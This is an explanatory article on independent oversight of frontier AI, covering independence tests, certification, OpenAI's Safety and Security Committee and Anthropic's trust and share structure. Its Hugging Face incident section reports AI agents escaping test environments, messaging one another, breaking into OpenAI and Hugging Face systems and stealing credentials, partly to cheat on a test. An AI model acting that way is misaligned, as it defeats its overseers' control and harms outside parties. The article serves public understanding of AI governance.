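# Independent oversight of advanced AI: review boards, auditors, certification and who checks them

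## What oversight bodies do and what makes them independent

Independent oversight of artificial intelligence means that someone other than an AI system's developer examines the system, or the developer's conduct, for the benefit of people who cannot do so themselves. The developer is usually a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and occasionally a government or a nonprofit. An oversight body is any person or institution whose job is to approve, certify or monitor what a developer makes or does. Some are committees of the developer's own board of directors, and others are trusts, private auditing firms, certifiers or public agencies. Most of the debate about them concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best.

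### Why outsiders cannot judge for themselves

Using a chatbot is a poor way to judge how well it would withstand a skilled attacker, and the evidence on such matters is hard to interpret even for people who have it. For example, testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets round a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, could find one in minutes at the beginning of 2025. A year later, it needed seven to ten hours for the newest models, according to Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, at a panel whose transcript appears in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). It is hard to tell from these figures whether ten hours would deter a criminal gang, or whether the institute's testers are better or worse than that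 gang at finding jailbreaks.

Much of the evidence is also secret, often for good reason. A full account of how a company tests whether its model can help make biological weapons could help somebody make one. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the working model, are worth stealing. Some systems run only inside the company, so tests of its public products don't cover them. Brundage and colleagues conclude that publication alone cannot give people well-founded trust in frontier systems, and that independent experts need access to what the companies keep private.

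The developer holds most of this material and decides who gets it. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or left out bad results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public learns and how to interpret it. Evidence about a system in use has to come from the hospital, bank or public office that runs it, and often nobody collects it. Even official auditors do not always get the data they request. In a Michigan case cited in the paper, the state's auditor general asked the Unemployment Insurance Agency for data on its algorithmic system. The agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to meet such requests, and it failed to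 produce credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits.

Many of the people who wrote these two papers work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more demand for it, but their description of the problem is hard to dispute. Developers have the access needed to assess their own systems but lack credibility, while outsiders are credible but lack that access. An oversight body is meant to have both, but its access usually comes from the developer, so it depends on the developer from the start.

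### Four parties and three tasks

Every oversight arrangement has four parties: the developer, the overseer, whoever appoints the overseer, and the people who rely on the overseer's verdict. The last group includes users, business customers, insurers, investors and lawmakers, and people who never chose to use the system, such as job applicants whose applications it sorts. People in this group seldom have a contract with the overseer and usually cannot tell a good verdict from a bad one.

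When a developer appoints its own assessor, anyone who trusts the verdict is also trusting the developer's choice of assessor. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standards bodies' vocabulary for this kind of work, reserves the term "third-party" for assessments by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. If an outside firm acts for the provider and under its control, its work counts as "first-party", the same category as a provider checking itself. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that Article 43 of the EU's AI Act provides for both internal control by the provider and assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to assess products before sale. The Act's duties on high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

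An overseer can approve an AI system before use, certify it against a standard, or monitor it afterwards. Approval requires the developer to wait for an answer before going ahead, so it is worth little unless the overseer can also refuse.

Certification means comparing a system or an organisation with a written standard and stating that it complies. Its value depends on what the standard covers. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a coffee pot and a standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not of the heating element. The pot could comply and still give its owner a shock. With AI, an assessment of a model often leaves out how the model is used. The same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and Kalkar and colleagues argue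 that a finding about one use or version should not carry over to another.

Monitoring is necessary because systems change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. Other industries have faced a slower form of this problem. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, requires the private firms that certify radio transmitters to keep sampling devices after certification and to report the results every year.

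Monitoring of AI may have to start before a system is released. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and testing. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a UN panel's report cited in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). An overseer whose only task was to approve releases would have had no reason to examine this activity.

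### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation, licensing

People use these words loosely, and a developer can benefit from the looseness, since "tested by outsiders" sounds much like "certified".

An evaluation measures what a system can do or how it behaves, much as a laboratory pumps water into a pipe to find out what pressure it withstands. Somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough. The jailbreak timings above are evaluation results.

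An audit is an outside examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices, using evidence that the public cannot see. It is similar to a financial audit, in which an accountant checks a company's invoices and bank statements before signing its annual accounts. Audits vary widely in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence each audit deserves.

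Certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets a standard. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency relies on independent certifiers, rather than manufacturers' own claims, to confirm that a refrigerator qualifies for the Energy Star label. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is itself competent and impartial. The US workplace safety regulator, for instance, recognises private laboratories that test workplace equipment and audits them to check that they still qualify. An employer buying a power drill can then look for the laboratory's mark instead of investigating the laboratory.

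A licensing law forbids an activity to anyone without permission, as the law forbids driving without a driving licence. A developer that holds a certificate for one product can freely sell another without one, but a licensing law would stop it from selling anything that required a licence it didn't have. A government may also license the checker rather than the developer. This is the idea behind the independent verification organisation, a private body that certifies AI developers or systems with government approval.

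### Six tests of independence

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, impartiality is objectivity about the outcome of an assessment, while independence is freedom from another's control or authority. Nobody can inspect an overseer's state of mind, so the following six questions are about what readers can check in its charter, contracts and accounts, where these are public.

1. Who appoints it? A developer that can pick among several auditors can pick the most lenient, and auditors who want the next job know this.

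2. Who pays it? The important thing is whether the payer can stop paying after a bad report. Bank supervisors live on state money or on a levy, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, so a bank that dislikes a finding cannot respond by cutting them off.

3. What can it see? An overseer that works from material the developer has picked out is checking the selection. It matters, too, whether the overseer can run its own tests. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but no record shows that it ran the models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, take this as one of several signs that a place in an evaluation does not bring control over its design, its publication or its continuation.

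4. What can it stop? The ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are separate powers, and Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most AI companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything. Holding the power is also different from using it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, though never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

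5. What may it publish? A body that cannot stop a release can still warn everyone else, unless its contract gives the developer a veto. It also needs the freedom to report what it was unable to examine. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a developer gains nothing by holding material back.

6. Who can remove it? Dismissal is the obvious form. A developer can also decline to renew a term, or withdraw the access without which the work cannot continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues put the test as "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".

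An oversight body can do well on some of these questions and poorly on others. Suppose a developer named Larkfield sets up the Larkfield Safety Council and places ten years of funding in a trust that it cannot take back. The council's seven members have staff badges and can examine any model, released or not. They publish a yearly report that nobody at the company may edit. The council does well on funding, access and publication, but Larkfield's chief executive appoints its members for two-year terms and decides who gets a second term, and the council can only advise.

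In March the council finds that Larkfield's next model gives real help to novice hackers, and it recommends a delay. Larkfield releases the model in April. The council's report comes out in December, eight months too late for anyone to act on it, and in the new year the two members who pressed hardest for the delay do not get a second term. Larkfield has broken no rule, and it can still truthfully tell customers that a separately funded council with full access reviews its models.

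Fixing only one of the faults might not help much. If the council could block releases, a chief executive who chooses its members would have good reason to choose people who never would. If an outside body made the appointments but the council could still only advise, Larkfield would get franker advice and could ignore it just as easily, at least until December. Adding up the tests a body passes is therefore a mistake, because a failure on one can cancel a pass on another. At NASA, a team with its own managers and its own budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. The reasoning, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it, is that no single kind of separation is enough.

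A body could pass all six and still be wrong. Kalkar and colleagues report a worry that AI evaluators and company staff come from the same small social and professional circles and think alike about which risks matter. A body's charter would not reveal this. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by the UK's technology department (DSIT), also describes assurance firms that struggle to find talent and to keep pace with AI development. An overseer that knows less than the developer will end up asking the developer to explain things, whatever its legal position.

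### Who checks the checker

The argument for having an overseer applies to the overseer too. Its work is technical, much of it is confidential, and the people who rely on it cannot easily tell whether it is any good. So somebody should check the overseer, somebody else should check that body, and so on without end. People have long expressed this regress problem with the Roman poet Juvenal's question, "who guards the guards?" Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "there is no last checker, only the next one", and do not think the problem has a solution.

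In practice, the chain of checks does end. For ordinary products, a certifier checks the manufacturer, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. Carnahan and Phelps explain that the accreditation body itself declares that it meets the international standard for such bodies, so the chain ends in the kind of self-declaration that certification was meant to replace. Peer assessment, in which staff of similar bodies evaluate one another, provides some support.

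That may be tolerable for kettles, where careless certification eventually leads to kitchen fires and complaints. Frontier AI provides less of this feedback because the failures people fear most are rare or have not yet happened. Oversight of the checkers is also limited. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for bodies that certify how an organisation manages its AI, but Kalkar and colleagues find no criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying the people who evaluate AI systems.

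Each higher level of oversight has an easier question to answer. No one may yet be able to determine whether a model is safe, but it is fairly easy to find out whether an auditor followed its stated method or owned shares in the developer. However, checkers at each higher level learn less about the model itself. Proposed remedies, such as a public body that inspects auditors, add levels and may strengthen oversight, but someone still has to decide which level should be the last.

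The kinds of body now in operation, with one example of each, are these:

| Kind of body | Example |
|---|---|
| Company committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| Controlling trust | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Advisory or review board of outsiders | Meta's Oversight Board |
| Hired auditor | Accenture, working for Anthropic |
| Certifier | Schellman, a private certification firm |
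| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute |

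## Safety committees inside AI companies

Most of the largest AI developers have an internal group that reviews new models before release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the best documented, because a court case, two state attorneys general and a serious accident have revealed facts that companies usually keep private. Its members are directors rather than staff, and it can stop a release, unlike the council at the imaginary Larkfield.

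### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

At OpenAI, a release decision starts with tests by the company's own staff. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattack and biological weapons. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

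The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, which recommends what safeguards the model needs. Top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the SSC oversees leadership's decisions. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release, and the committee is also in regular contact with members of the safety and security teams.

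Suppose the testers find that a new model can plan attacks on hospital networks. The Safety Advisory Group wants another month to work on safeguards, but the chief executive, with a rival's launch due next week, overrules it. Only the SSC can then require the extra month. Unless someone on the safety team speaks up, the SSC will probably hear about the dispute from the chief executive.

The committee therefore relies heavily on staff whose jobs and teams the company controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

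Parts of the process may also have no legal force. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate document to comply with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models used outside the company but only some internal uses. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of two advocacy groups that regard OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public, notes that the Safety Advisory Group's duty to rule on thresholds and safeguards appears in the older rulebook but not in the newer one. OpenAI could probably skip those rulings without breaking the state law.

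### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 as an advisory body to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees were also members, including the heads of preparedness and security. The committee's first task was to review the company's safeguards over 90 days and make recommendations to the board. Altman was therefore helping to review his own management, and could then vote on the recommendations as a director.

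After the review, in September 2024, OpenAI turned the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) into what it called an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee gained the authority, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

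These arrangements still rested on a decision by OpenAI's own board, which could presumably have reversed it. That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, and OpenAI wanted both to agree not to object to the reorganisation. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

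Both officials obtained commitments about the SSC in return. Kolter told the Associated Press that these largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The main difference is that somebody outside OpenAI can now hold the company to these commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI must give the state advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, a San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. However, the memorandum requires only notice of such changes, not the state's permission, and the attorney general relied on what OpenAI had told his office when he signed it.

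### What the committee may demand or halt

The two agreements give the SSC these powers:

- It oversees and reviews safety and security practices across OpenAI and the companies it controls, in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, under a contract between the nonprofit and the company.
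- It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting the release of a model or system, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and board committees, and receives the information that those directors regularly get, plus anything they get about safety and security.

The committee's most important power is to block a model's release, even if the model passes every test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In these decisions, members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

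It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. The agreements mention halting a release but not halting training. An order to stop a test might count as a measure to reduce risk, or the approval right might cover it. Neither the contract that sets out that right nor the September 2024 board resolution that first defined the committee's authority is public.

The meaning of "safety and security" is also uncertain. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the phrase covers all actions and decisions of the committee's members, but this does little to clarify which decisions should reach the committee. For example, the campaign has asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a military contract is a safety matter. Kolter takes a broad view, telling the Associated Press that the committee's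 work includes chatbots' effects on mental health as well as bioweapons and cyberattacks.

The agreements give the committee no budget of its own and no express right to publish what it finds. But they require the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides, so the committee could probably have a full-time staff if the board asked for one.

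### The record before July 2026

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later, he answered the question as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

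Kolter's testimony that the committee has delayed models is the best evidence that it does more than receive briefings. He is the committee's own chair, but he had reason to be careful in court. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so his words could describe a two-day delay to finish some paperwork or a two-month delay that prevented a disaster.

The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. It may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much. An overseer's authority is easiest to judge when the overseer and the company disagree, and no such disagreement is on record.

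### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately in isolated test environments, but they left those environments, set up a way to exchange messages, and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a primary motive was to cheat on the test by finding solutions online. The model most responsible was for internal research only and ran with fewer safeguards than a public product, because the testers wanted to measure its full ability.

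About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to figures that Not For Private Gain draws from OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation. Over one weekend they carried out more than 17,000 actions against the company. They stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

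The dates come from OpenAI's account and the campaign's report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advise that stopping them "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
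| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and trace the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

OpenAI thus took about eight weeks from its staff's first sighting to understand what was happening, and nine days from the break-in to connect it with its own models. By then the victim had gone public.

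Some of the delay occurred because teams did not pass information on. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen agents using it in May. OpenAI also admits that its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. If a warning could not get from one OpenAI team to another, it probably did not reach a committee of part-time directors.

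What the SSC knew is not public. On 24 July, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", which describes the committee's role after the event. In its September report, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it had any part in the decisions leading up to the attack.

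The remedy depends on whether the committee heard anything before July. If it heard nothing, it needs better access to information. If it did hear and let the tests continue, either its judgment was poor or it did not think it could stop a test. Its clearest power, to halt a release, did not apply because OpenAI did not intend to release the main model.

Outsiders have since tried to get more detail. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a letter, Rep. Casar's office called OpenAI's answers insufficient and objected that the company had not released its logs. The California attorney general's office is also investigating, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements.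 That inquiry may matter most for the SSC because the office can go to court over the commitments about the committee.

### The critics' case

Critics mostly accept that the SSC has strong powers on paper but doubt that it can use them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later he co-signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit worked full-time on overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grant-making and general operations, and still had no chief executive.

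A few directors with other jobs cannot read thousands of pages of test results for each model, let alone look for what the results leave out. Without staff of their own, they must depend on summaries from the people they oversee. OpenAI may have assigned people to help the committee without announcing it, and if so, it could easily answer the criticism by saying how many. Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, does not suggest that it has. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

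In early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, with Kolter the only exception. A director on both boards may have to delay a product for the nonprofit's sake and then answer for the lost sales as a director of the company. The memorandum requires these directors to attend yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps to give it.

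Not For Private Gain reports that six of OpenAI's ten directors have commercial ties to the company or its market. One of them is Adam D'Angelo, a founding member of the Safety and Security Committee, whose company Quora runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. Directors from the industry bring knowledge that a committee of outsiders would lack, but a customer who depends on OpenAI's newest models has a reason to want them released on time.

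By September 2026, the committee had not fixed weaknesses in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, although the company was supposed to review it at least once a year. The framework has no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had to work out the safeguards at the moment it needed them.

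The public has few ways to check any of this. The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. The restructuring was complete in late October 2025, and no report had appeared by early September 2026. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no mission report and no findings from the SSC. OpenAI published its own long account of the Hugging Face incident in August, but the committee's conclusions remain unknown.

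### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has answered some of the criticism. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and to the SSC, about six weeks before the deadline for naming a second director who would not sit on the company's board. Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and researches AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still also sit on the company's board.

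Christiano has the technical knowledge to question a safety team closely, which probably matters more to the committee than the exact number of directors. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he is not a complete outsider. He also advises the US government centre that evaluates frontier models. He is one of the few people qualified for both jobs, but he has had to give up part of his government role to join the committee. The OpenAI Foundation says he will take no part there in any model evaluations or in anything to do with OpenAI.

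OpenAI also paused training twice. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. The run restarted on 28 August. A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and followed another case in which a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses show that the company will accept some delay, at least in the months after an embarrassing accident. They are weaker evidence about the SSC, because it is not clear that the committee ordered either one.

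In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and admitted that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI because each new level of ability brings surprises.

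The new rules followed in November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. The first review fills a gap, but it would not have covered the Hugging Face agents, which were still at the research stage. For them, the relevant changes are the limits on internet access and the documents required before training.

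If the leaders who want to train a model also approve its safety case, OpenAI will have better records of its decisions but not much more independence. In November, the company also announced a pilot in which four outside research organisations work inside OpenAI as embedded assessors.

The committee may have lost some of its informal sources. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the work on safety cases, and Korbak had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter addressed to the SSC among others, the three deny leaking to the press or sharing information beyond their jobs, and warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. The letter gives only their side, but a committee that depends on employees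 speaking candidly has a problem if those employees believe, rightly or wrongly, that doing so could get them fired.

### Other companies and the case for internal audit

Other large developers have left these decisions to executives. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework, internal councils approve the plan for dealing with a model that nears a dangerous level of ability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council. Microsoft's framework, published the same month, gives the final decision to the executives in charge of the company's AI governance programme or their delegates. Meta's gives it to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model.

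None of these three frameworks gives a committee of non-executive directors the power to halt a release, so OpenAI's arrangement is the strongest of the four on paper. But it still needs someone to find out what is happening inside the company and tell the directors. Other industries usually give this job to internal auditors.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that companies developing the most advanced AI should have internal auditors. These auditors are employees, but they report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee, and not to the managers whose work they check. Schuett uses a model from the auditing profession that divides the work of managing risk into three lines. The first line is the people who build and run a product, who manage its risks from day to day. The second is risk and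 compliance specialists, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal auditors, who tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

At OpenAI, the researchers who train and test models would be the first line of defense, and the Safety Advisory Group performs much of the second line's role. An internal auditor could ask simple questions, such as whether the monitors were switched on during the hacking tests and who received the late-May report about agents exchanging messages, without having to decide whether Astra is safe. Someone with the right to ask such questions in June might have found the problem before Hugging Face did. Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, which would let worried employees reach the board without going through their managers.

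Schuett accepts that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. Recognising bad practice is very hard in AI, because the methods change every few months and few people understand them. Auditors on the company's payroll also have careers to think about, so they will have little independence unless the board controls their appointment, pay and dismissal.

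Internal auditors at OpenAI could report to either of two board committees. The memorandum requires the company to have an audit and risk committee made up of independent directors, and internal auditors would usually report to it. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that this committee exists. If the auditors reported to the Safety and Security Committee instead, they would answer to directors who are allowed to consider only the mission in safety decisions, and the committee would get the full-time staff that its critics say it lacks.

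## Trusts and nonprofits that appoint a company's directors

Safety committees and internal auditors answer to a company's directors, so their independence depends partly on who chooses those directors. In most companies, shareholders choose them, and most shareholders want profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given much of this power to a separate body with a public mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's board.

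### Control by appointment

Anthropic's trustees cannot order staff to hold back a dangerous model. They choose directors, who supervise the chief executive. Trustees who think Anthropic is taking too many risks can advise it to slow down, and if that fails they can replace directors. The new directors could then order a delay or dismiss the chief executive.

Some accounts make the trust sound more powerful than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to block important decisions. Anthropic filed for its IPO a few days later. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company expressly states in the filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trust can block anything, it probably has to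 do so through the directors it appoints.

A model release might not even go to Anthropic's directors for a decision. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who heads the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that such decisions go to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself. Anthropic's trust has a broader power, since it can change who governs the company, but that power is slow to use against a model due out within days.

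### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US markets regulator before selling shares to the public, it set out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
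| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, and the founders | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

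The trust and the founders each have a majority, but in different votes. The founders have 50.1% of the shareholder vote on ordinary resolutions, where the trust has no say. Their share doesn't count when the trust fills one of its seats on the board. Together, the trust and the founders can elect every director.

Public shareholders get very little control. Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many Anthropic issues (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Based on Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders' shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not affect the other 50.1% of the vote.

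A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them can settle most questions that go to shareholders. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public's shares can affect the result. The founders' control ends once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Until then, the number needed for a majority shrinks as founders leave, and with three left, two would be enough. The group leaves out one co-founder, Ben Mann, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

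### Who wins a contested board vote

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. In October 2026 the directors it had appointed were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat was empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

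The trust's appointees first held a majority on the board in April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted in an online discussion. The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, another director the trust had appointed, resigned in May. The trust had still not replaced him in late October.

Suppose the board votes on whether to postpone a new model. The trust's directors favour a delay and the other three oppose it. The result depends on whether the trust has filled its seats and whether its directors stay together:

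| Situation | For delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| All seats filled, one trust-appointed director sides with management | 3 | 4 | No delay |
| One trust seat vacant | 3 | 3 | Tie, which the chief executive breaks |

Anthropic's charter before the flotation let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote, according to a blogger called loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Anthropic may have changed this rule when it went public. If it has not, an empty trust seat gives the deciding vote to the executive whom the board is supposed to supervise. The trust can largely prevent this by filling the seat.

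The directors appointed by the trust also don't have to vote as the trustees would like. Their legal duties are to the company, and because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. Hastings could decide in good faith that delaying a model's release would do more harm than good. The trustees could replace him afterwards, but the model would already have been released.

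### Who can overrule the trust

Until the flotation papers appeared, outsiders knew little about how anyone could overrule or end the trust. Its governing agreement was secret, and loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes how employees can check the trust's power over Anthropic's board. When the trust appoints one of its four "designated" directors, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of the employees.

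This could end the trust's majority. If only one of its seats is "designated", the trust controls three seats outright and the founders control three through their Class F share. Employees could then decide who fills the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026) probably has this in mind when he concludes, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

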